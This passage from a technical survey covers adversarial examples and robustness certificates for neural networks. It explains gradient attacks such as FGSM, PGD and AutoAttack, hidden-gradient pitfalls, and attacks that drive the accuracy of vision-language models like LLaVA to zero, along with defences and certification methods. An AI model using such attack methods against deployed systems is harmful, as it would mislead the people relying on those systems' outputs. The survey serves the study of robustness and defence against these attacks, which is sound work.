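# Adversarial vulnerability of deep networks and robustness guarantees for outputs and for features

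## Adversarial examples, features and the kinds of guarantee

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model's answer changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a common illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person.

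Two research groups reported the effect in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 paper, posted online in 2017), studied it as a security problem by attacking classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords. They used the gradient of the classifier's score to choose which keywords to add. After 5 to 10 additions, a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period, misclassified almost every malicious file as harmless. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". According to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), *Lipschitz Thinking*, Szegedy's group partly explained the fragility by showing that the layers of a network can greatly amplify a small change. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space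 Smoothing*, still list it among the critical safety problems of language models that also take images, among which they include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Failing to find adversarial examples is weak evidence that a network is robust. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Random testing provides even weaker evidence. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, tested small image classifiers with random perturbations and found that the robustness properties held in more than 98% of cases. When they ran Marabou, a program that searches for proofs, on similar networks with ordinary training, it could prove robustness for at most 1.5% of the images.

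A certificate is a proof that a given quantity cannot change by more than a stated amount under any attack within a stated limit. What it guarantees depends on whether that quantity is an output of the network or one of its features.

### Encoder and readout

We can treat a network as an encoder followed by a readout. The encoder, g, turns an input x into a vector of numbers, the features z = g(x). The readout, h, turns the features into an answer, so the whole network computes h(g(x)). In an image classifier, the readout is often the last layer, a matrix W that converts the features into one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) study this arrangement in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. A readout can also be a rule that retrieves the closest caption for a picture, or an entire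 language model that takes image features as part of its input.

The encoder and the classifier are often trained by different people at different times. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) describes "encoder as a service", in which a company trains a general-purpose encoder and offers it through the cloud. Each customer then builds a classifier on the features for its own task (a downstream task). The customer cannot look inside the encoder, and the company need not know what its customers build. One guarantee about the features could therefore serve every customer, provided that it carried over to the outputs of their classifiers.

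The papers use the same letters for different functions. Qu and colleagues mostly write f for the encoder and g for the classifier, but sometimes swap the two. Xia and colleagues write f with the subscript e for the encoder and d for the decoder, and Cohen and colleagues use g for a complete classifier.

### Measuring a change, and what a certificate contains

The attacker adds a change δ to the input x and submits x + δ. The Euclidean norm of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the Euclidean norm is 0.5 and the maximum norm is 0.4.

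A robustness figure means little without its norm, because the same change to an image can have very different sizes under the Euclidean and maximum norms. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues calculate that a Euclidean change of 1.0 can move one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A maximum-norm limit of 8 levels lets every pixel move by 8 levels at once, which on a 224 by 224 colour image amounts to a Euclidean change of about 12.

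The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the chosen norm. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the attacker may use the δ above; with a budget of 0.3, the attacker may not. The certified radius at an input is the largest perturbation size for which the certificate holds there. For a linear classifier that answers yes when w·x + b is positive, Cohen and colleagues note that the exact Euclidean value is

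$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert_2},$$

which is simply the distance from x to the decision boundary. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), it comes to 8/5, or 1.6. For deep networks, the methods that compute certificates usually settle for a smaller number than the true distance.

A certified radius applies to one input. A classifier generally cannot guarantee the same minimum radius at every possible input, because the regions of different classes meet somewhere, and a very small change to an input near that boundary can change its label. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that only very artificial functions are exceptions. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the perturbation budget. If a model labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, and 55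 of those 80 have a certified radius of at least 0.3, its certified accuracy at 0.3 is 55%.

A certificate proves only that a model's output is stable, so correctness has to be established separately. Brau and colleagues stress that where a model is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. They also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A linear classifier with tiny margins is easy to certify but also easy to fool, while a network trained heavily on altered images may be hard to fool but offer no way to prove it.

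Two more quantities link changes in the input to changes in the answer. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, so scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.3 give a margin of 0.6. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For example, the function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁, x₂) has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 3. If a layer with constant 2 follows it, the two together have a constant of at most 6.

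### A two-number example

Real encoders have millions of parameters, but two input numbers are enough to show where guarantees go astray. Take the input x = (1, 0.2), the encoder g(x) = (x₁, 0.1·x₂) and a Euclidean budget of 0.3. The features are g(x) = (1, 0.02). Two customers have built readouts on them:

- Readout A answers yes when the first feature exceeds 0.5.
- Readout B answers yes when the second feature exceeds 0.

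Both answer yes at x. A change δ = (δ₁, δ₂) moves the features by (δ₁, 0.1·δ₂), and the length of that movement satisfies

$$\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + 0.01\,\delta_2^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2} \;\le\; 0.3.$$

So the feature displacement, the distance between the clean and perturbed features, is at most 0.3, and δ = (0.3, 0) reaches that limit.

Readout A is safe because the first feature starts at 1 and can fall no lower than 0.7, well above 0.5. Readout B can be changed by δ = (0, −0.3), which turns the input into (1, −0.1) and the features into (1, −0.01). The second feature crosses zero and B's output changes to no, although the features have moved by only 0.03, a tenth of the bound.

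The distance formula leads to the same conclusion. In input space, the boundary of A is 0.5 away and that of B is 0.2 away, so a perturbation budget of 0.3 reaches only B's. In feature space, the distances are 0.5 and 0.02, because the encoder has shrunk one direction tenfold and left the other unchanged. Qu and colleagues therefore have good reason to distinguish between the two kinds of radius.

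### Four claims that sound alike

Papers use "robust" for at least four different claims, each about all changes δ within the budget ε. Suppose the readout computes a vector of scores, s(x), before producing an answer.

- The label claim: the answer does not change, so h(g(x + δ)) = h(g(x)).
- The score claim: the scores move by at most a stated amount τ, so ‖s(x + δ) − s(x)‖ ≤ τ.
- The feature claim: the features move by at most a stated amount ρ, so ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ρ.
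- The every-readout claim: for each readout h in a stated class H, the answer h(g(x + δ)) equals h(g(x)).

The score claim yields the label claim only when the margin is large enough. If the score vector can move a Euclidean distance τ, then in the worst case the winner falls by τ/√2 and its closest rival rises by τ/√2, which reduces the lead by √2·τ. The label is therefore safe when the margin exceeds √2·τ (or 2τ, if τ is in the maximum norm). The margin of 0.6 from above guarantees the label for a Euclidean τ of 0.4 but not 0.5. A known Lipschitz constant L for the map from input to scores gives the score claim with τ = L·ε, and the label then holds for every input change smaller than the margin divided by √2·L. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) used this relation to certify large networks with little computation.

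Without the margin condition, neither claim implies the other. Casadio and colleagues imagine a blurry handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% confidence. A small change to the image that lowers the confidence to 49% flips the label, even though the scores hardly move. If the change instead raises it to 91%, the scores move a lot but the label stays the same.

The gap between limiting how far the scores move and fixing the label is large in practice too. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks to limit how much the scores could change per unit of change in the input, then used Marabou to check 200 test images under perturbations of up to 0.1 in the maximum norm. For pictures of clothing, the scores, which ranged from −100 to 100, provably moved by no more than 10 on every image, but the label was provably fixed on only 34% of them. For traffic signs, the score bound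 held on 97% of images and the label was provably fixed on 4.5%. The label test also required the label to be correct, but that explains little of the difference, since slightly larger networks with the same training classified 86.6% of clothing images and 93.1% of traffic signs correctly.

The running example shows the same problem. A's score is the first feature minus 0.5, and B's score is the second feature. The budget allows A's score to move by 0.3 and B's by only 0.03. B has a much tighter score bound than A, but only B flips, because its score started at 0.02, which is less than the 0.03 it can move.

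Turning a bound on the features into a bound on the scores requires a condition on the readout. If the scores have Lipschitz constant K as a function of the features, a feature bound of ρ gives a score bound of K·ρ. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) say only that one can hope for a robust model from robust features if the classifier on top is "reasonably Lipschitz". They also require the features to vary across the data, because an encoder that maps every input to the same point has ρ = 0 but is useless.

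One can also go straight from features to label. The label is safe if the readout gives the same answer everywhere within distance ρ of g(x). For a linear readout with weight rows W₁, W₂ and so on, and winning class y, the theorem of Nern and colleagues turns this into a number to check:

$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x) \rVert_2 \;\le\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{s_y(x) - s_j(x)}{\lVert W_y - W_j \rVert_2}.$$

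The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from g(x) to the nearest boundary. It is safer to read the inequality as strict, because the two scores tie on the boundary. The distance is 0.5 for A, which exceeds the bound of 0.3, but only 0.02 for B, which does not.

Failing this test does not prove that an attack exists. If the input moves to (1, 0.5), B becomes safe, since the second input number cannot fall below 0.2. But B still fails the test, because its boundary is now 0.05 away in feature space, far less than 0.3. The bound of 0.3 describes a full disc around g(x), whereas the features can reach only a flat ellipse inside it that extends 0.3 horizontally and 0.03 vertically from the centre.

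A robustness guarantee for outputs does not imply one for features. Replacing the encoder with g(x) = (x₁, 100·x₂) lets the features move a distance of 30, but A still cannot be flipped and its score still moves by at most 0.3, because A ignores the second feature.

The every-readout claim is the one a provider of encoders would most like to make, and by definition it includes the label claim for each readout in H. A feature bound ρ establishes it when every readout in H gives a constant answer within distance ρ of g(x). For yes/no readouts with a straight boundary, the feature bound and the every-readout claim are equivalent, because features that can move further than ρ can cross some straight boundary just beyond ρ, which flips the readout with that boundary. Since the condition on readouts is set around g(x), H depends on the input as well as on the encoder. At x = (1, 0.2), with ρ =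 0.3, H contains A but not B.

Careful authors specify which readouts their guarantees cover. Xia and colleagues guarantee protection for "compatible" heads, such as linear heads and heads that compare directions, for which they can work out the geometry exactly. For features, they guarantee a minimum cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way and equals 1 for identical directions. Even a high minimum does not remove the need for a condition on the readout, because the change that flips B leaves the old and new features with a cosine similarity of about 0.9995.

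## Finding adversarial examples and explaining why they exist

### How to attack a classifier

To test a classifier by attack, an evaluator takes the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and searches around each one for a change within the perturbation budget that alters the label. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the search fails. A search can miss an adversarial example, so this figure can be too high but never too low, whereas certified accuracy can only be too low. The two figures are close for one small network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, but it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

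An evaluator who has the network's weights can do much better than guess. The training loss L is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to the input shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to build an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

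$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, this step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

A single step works well only if the gradient at x remains a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the version for the maximum norm as

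$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size and the projection Π returns any point that has left the budget to the nearest point inside it. In the maximum norm, that means clipping each pixel separately. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at level 100 and keeps moving up goes through 102, 104 and 106 to 108, and stays there. For a Euclidean budget, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ whenever it is longer than ε.

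By convention, most evaluations use a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Robustness in one norm may not carry over to another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a large ImageNet network against maximum-norm changes only. Its robust accuracy was 71.0% at 4/255 in that norm and 70.4% at a Euclidean budget of 2, but 46.7% when the budget limited the sum of the absolute changes to 75.

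The number and size of the steps affect how thoroughly the attack searches. A pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range must move 2ε to reach the other, so the steps should add up to more than that. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses 20 steps of 0.15ε, a total of 3ε, while Stevinson and colleagues use 50 steps of ε/4. They also run each attack five times from different starting points (restarts), because a single run can get stuck. An input counts as robust only if every run fails, so extra restarts can lower the robust accuracy but never raise it.

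A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A 100-step attack against a single reference answer per question reduced its average accuracy to 12.5%. A stronger attack, which used several reference answers and attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, reduced it to zero. For a version of LLaVA with a hardened image encoder, the same two attacks reduced accuracy to 25.9% and 14.2%.

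AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, reduces the room for such mistakes by fixing the procedure in advance. It combines four attacks, and an input must survive all of them:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss
- the same algorithm with a loss built from a ratio of score differences
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary
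- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

The ratio of score differences avoids a numerical failure of the ordinary loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes neither the labels nor the ratio, but it brings the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the gradient of the ordinary loss rounds to zero.

### Hidden gradients

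Readout B from the two-number example answers yes at x = (1, 0.2) and flips when the second input drops below zero. Suppose we add a step that rounds every input to the nearest 0.1. Tiny changes no longer affect the rounded values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a PGD run that starts at x never moves. B looks robust in the test, but lowering the second input by 0.3 still flips the answer. An attacker can get around the rounding by computing the gradient as if that step were not there.

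Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on hidden gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. To compute gradients for these attacks, they replaced any step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, and if a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

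They also listed symptoms that an evaluator can check for, such as a single-step attack beating a many-step one, or an attack without gradients beating one with them. The evaluator can also raise the perturbation budget to half the pixel range. The attacker can then turn every image into the same plain grey, so accuracy well above chance means the attack is failing.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences, even though the defenders had already tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the specific defence. AutoAttack does not replace adaptive attacks. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, and some of the differences are large. One defence's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators tried adversarial examples made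 for the network on which it was based. The accuracy of another, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack.

### The linear explanation

Early speculation blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse: networks are too linear. Suppose a score is w·x, with n input values and weights whose mean absolute size is m. The attacker gains most by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives

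$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\,m\,n.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, or one brightness level, in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, though each pixel contributes very little. If the signs of the changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.015 (with weights of equal size). This explains why random noise is so much less harmful than a chosen change of the same size.

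The argument also fits the fact that simple classifiers are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images and 99% of the attacked ones. They also suggested that an attack on one network often works on another because both have learned similar weights.

Whether a shift of 5.9 changes the label depends on the margin. A more serious objection to the linear explanation is that deep networks are not linear. Many are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions and the network applies a different linear formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a straight line through input space crosses from one region to the next. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its gradient-sign adversarial example should lie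 in the same region. They did not, and the line towards the adversarial example crossed significantly more regions than lines in random directions.

That result refutes the assumption that the network is exactly linear between the two images. The argument probably still holds in practice, because a function can cross many boundaries between regions while its slope changes little at each one. Networks are nonlinear enough that PGD's extra steps help, though a one-step attack that ignores the nonlinearity evidently still works.

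### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because photographs contain many features that predict the label well but that a small change to the image can reverse. A feature here is any pattern in the input that correlates with the label, not an entry in an encoder's output. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn these fragile features along with the robust ones.

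They tested this by building two kinds of training set from CIFAR-10. One kept mainly the sturdy patterns. For each training image, they started from a different image and adjusted its pixels until a network that already resisted attacks gave it nearly the same features as the original. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images reached 85.4% accuracy on the normal test set and 48.2% under attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%.

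To make the other set, they chose a wrong class for each image, used PGD to alter the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class, and labelled the altered image with it. To a person, the set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

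A stricter version of the experiment always used the next class in the list as the wrong label, so the visible content of a training image consistently predicted that wrong label. A network that relied on visible content would therefore get normal test images wrong, yet the new network labelled 43.7% of them correctly. The tiny perturbations must have contained information about the classes that also applies to unaltered photographs. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial perturbations are meaningless noise peculiar to one network, although it does not show that every adversarial example works this way.

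### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If some useful patterns are fragile, a network that ignores them should be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proved this for an artificial problem. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability p and the opposite label otherwise, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label.

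Suppose the strong clue matches the label with probability p = 0.95, and there are 10,000 weak clues, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak clues has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and it gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each number by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03 times the label, and the average is then right about 0.1% of the time. The strong clue is right only 95% of the time, but a change of 0.06 cannot flip it.

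No cleverer classifier escapes. When the budget is at least twice the lean of the weak clues, any classifier with an error rate of at most δ on clean inputs has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be no higher than 19 × 0.01, or 19%.

This problem is designed so that the robust evidence is unreliable, which forces a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Photographs may not force the same trade-off, since people recognise them accurately and are rarely misled by small changes. Still, existing defences reduce accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss in accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four tests. About half of those comparisons used a similar design because no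 figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

The loss can be reduced, however. When Wang and colleagues moved from a medium-sized network and about a million images to a larger network and more than a billion images, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 83.3% on clean ImageNet photographs and from 52.5% to 68.2% under a 20-step PGD attack. Some of the loss in smaller experiments therefore seems to come from a shortage of data and network capacity.

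### Network size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, made the role of capacity precise. They considered n training examples of dimension d with partly random labels. For data that are spread out in a suitable way, any ordinary network with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than their noise allows must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

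$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. About 50,000 parameters could be enough to memorise the labels, but the formula then gives a Lipschitz constant of at least √3,072, or about 55. Lowering the bound to 1 takes about 154 million parameters. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only the rough scale.

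A large network is thus necessary for a smooth fit, but the law does not imply that it is sufficient. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 0.0% for an ordinary network with the WideResNet-28-10 design. A network of the same design trained on adversarial examples scores 67.73%, and the number of parameters cannot explain the difference.

Experiments at larger scale fit the law better. Wang and colleagues found that replacing their large network with a very large one raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points with about a million training images, but by 2.2 points with about 13 million. Extra capacity seems to help mainly when there is enough training data.

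### Concepts that share neurons

More recent work looks inside the network. A layer with a few hundred neurons may have to represent thousands of concepts, such as "fur" or "wheel". According to the superposition hypothesis, it does so by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. If concept i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), then the reading for concept j is

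$$v_j\cdot h \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference. It has the same form as Goodfellow's sum, with concepts in place of pixels. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 50 concepts each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.25 to the target's reading, five times what raising the target alone by 0.05 would add.

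Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any change. A small linear network had to squeeze k classes through m numbers. When m equalled k, the classes did not overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at all. With fewer numbers than classes, attacks succeeded. The best change for moving an input from class j to class k follows from the weights,

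$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where the matrix Wₑ turns inputs into features and wⱼ and wₖ are the readout's weights for the two classes. The changes that PGD found matched this direction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 numbers and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

The overlaps also helped explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. This rose to 98% when the training data imposed one particular arrangement.

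For image classifiers the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class weights to predict how each attack would affect the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the last layer had 2 numbers for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had 10. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that this analysis relies on overlaps in the final readout and does not identify the concepts in earlier layers.

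Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied the reverse effect, that of robustness on superposition. In small artificial networks, training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap between concepts. They could not measure overlap directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The autoencoder reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust classifiers, which suggests less overlap. In the classifier's final stage, PGD examples activated about 351 of the listed directions on average, compared with 126 for clean images.

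### Where the explanations conflict

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to fragile patterns in the data, which would make any network that relies on those patterns for accuracy vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to overlap in how a network encodes the data, so the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

In the artificial task, changing only the network's width made the attacks disappear, so encoding alone can make a network vulnerable. The result from the mislabelled training set seems to support the explanation that vulnerability comes from the data. But Gorton and Lewis argue that a perturbation made of many overlapping concepts would also contain real information about the target class, which a new network could learn from. If so, the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

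A shortage of dimensions in the last layer cannot fully explain adversarial vulnerability, because the undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 640 for only ten classes and attacks still reduce its accuracy to zero. Overlap could persist in earlier layers, or training could leave most of the 640 dimensions almost unused. Stevinson and colleagues found support for the second possibility. When they increased the penalty on large weights, the effective dimension of a 384-number layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted pattern of attack rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

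No one has yet reduced overlap in a real image classifier by some means other than adversarial training and then measured whether robustness improves. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to do this. Until someone does, the safest interpretation is that several causes contribute. The linear argument, the weak clues described by Tsipras and colleagues, and the overlapping concepts are compatible in that they all involve many small effects that an attacker can push in the same direction.

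### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence trains the network on attacks against itself. Wang and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the attacker's most damaging change to the input, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights θ that keep this loss low. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, holds the resulting changes fixed and updates the weights as usual. The trainer then repeats the process with new attacks, since the old ones were computed for the previous weights.

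For a linear yes/no classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst change reduces the score in favour of the correct answer by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the 5.9 in the example above. For a deep network, PGD finds only an approximate solution. It may miss a worse change even when the training loss is low, so adversarial training gives no certificate of robustness.

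Goodfellow and colleagues trained on examples from the one-step attack, which cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86% to 90%. The main drawback of adversarial training is computation. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They made it practical at large scale by starting with small images and one-step attacks, then finishing with a short period of full-size images and three-step attacks.

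### How robust current models are

The table gives robust accuracy for maximum-norm budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so its two halves are not comparable.

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, 2018 (RobustBench) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Current leader (RobustBench) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
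| ImageNet | RobustBench leader (Bunzel) | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The CIFAR-10 leader, from 2024, used 300 million synthetic images in training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Bunzel gives a higher record of 75.28%, but that is an AutoAttack score for a modified version of the same network, which RobustBench lists at 73.10% after an adaptive attack. According to Bunzel, the newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so progress on these benchmarks has slowed or moved elsewhere. The leader still fails on about a quarter of the images, which are tiny photographs in only ten classes.

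Language models that take images as input can be much more fragile. In tests by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA answered 54.6% of questions correctly on clean pictures and none under their stronger attack. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also found that LLaVA almost completely failed at 8/255. Using an image encoder adversarially trained on a very large collection of pictures and captions raised accuracy under attack to 25.9%. Adversarially training the rest of the model as well raised it to 30.2%, with 49.4% on clean pictures.

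Whether adversarial training worked depended on the encoder. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under attack stayed at zero. Attacks changed the ordinary encoder's features so much that the language model could do little with them. The features of a clean picture and its attacked copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, compared with about 0.95 for the robust encoder with adversarial training. An attacker can also target the features directly.

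Adding random noise to images before LLaVA processed them also restored much of the lost accuracy, even against an attacker who averaged gradients over many noisy copies. Malik and colleagues warn that the noise does not protect against an attacker who knows everything about the defence and adapts to it.

Vulnerability seems to vary between models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tried to make several small open models respond to one picture as if it were an unrelated picture. At larger budgets the attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, but on Phi-3.5-Vision it succeeded only about 2% of the time at any budget. The low rate may reflect either real robustness or hidden gradients.

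## Certifying that the output will not change

Researchers can prove much less robustness than they measure by attack. At a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the RobustBench leader has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under attack. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 35.49% at the same budget for a different network, which was designed to be provable. Networks that are easy to certify tend to be less accurate even on unaltered images (this one labels 57.19% of them correctly), and proofs can fail for images that are in fact safe.

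Most output certificates come from one of three methods. Bound propagation tracks the range of values each neuron can take, Lipschitz methods bound how much the network's output can change relative to a change in its input, and randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer with a vote among its answers on noisy copies of the input.

### Pushing intervals through the layers

Bound propagation starts from the set of inputs that the attacker can reach and works forward through the network. It requires the network's weights. The simplest version stores only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value.

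Take a network with two inputs, x = (1, 1), and a maximum-norm budget of 1, so that each input can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The first layer computes

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

The network then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and answers yes when the score

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) + b$$

is positive. At x the score is 2 + b.

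If the inputs to a linear layer Wx + c have interval midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wm + c and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Here the midpoints are (2, 0) and both half-widths are 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 4 and h₂ between −2 and 2. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to [0, 2]. The score is therefore at least 0 − 2 + b. If b = 2.5, this lower bound is 0.5, which proves that the answer stays yes. If b = 1.5, it is −0.5, so the bound can't rule out a change in the answer.

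In fact the score can never fall below b. The interval calculation combined the lowest h₁, which occurs at the input (0, 0), with the highest h₂, which occurs at (2, 0), but no single input produces both. In a deep network this kind of error feeds into the next layer's intervals and grows. The method's advantage is speed, since it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

### Replacing intervals with linear bounds

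CROWN, a method from 2018, tracks how each neuron depends on the input. Qu and colleagues describe it as enclosing every output score between two linear functions of the input, then searching for the largest radius at which the predicted class's lower bound stays above every other class's upper bound.

Linear layers are already linear, so only ReLU needs an approximation. If a neuron's value h lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

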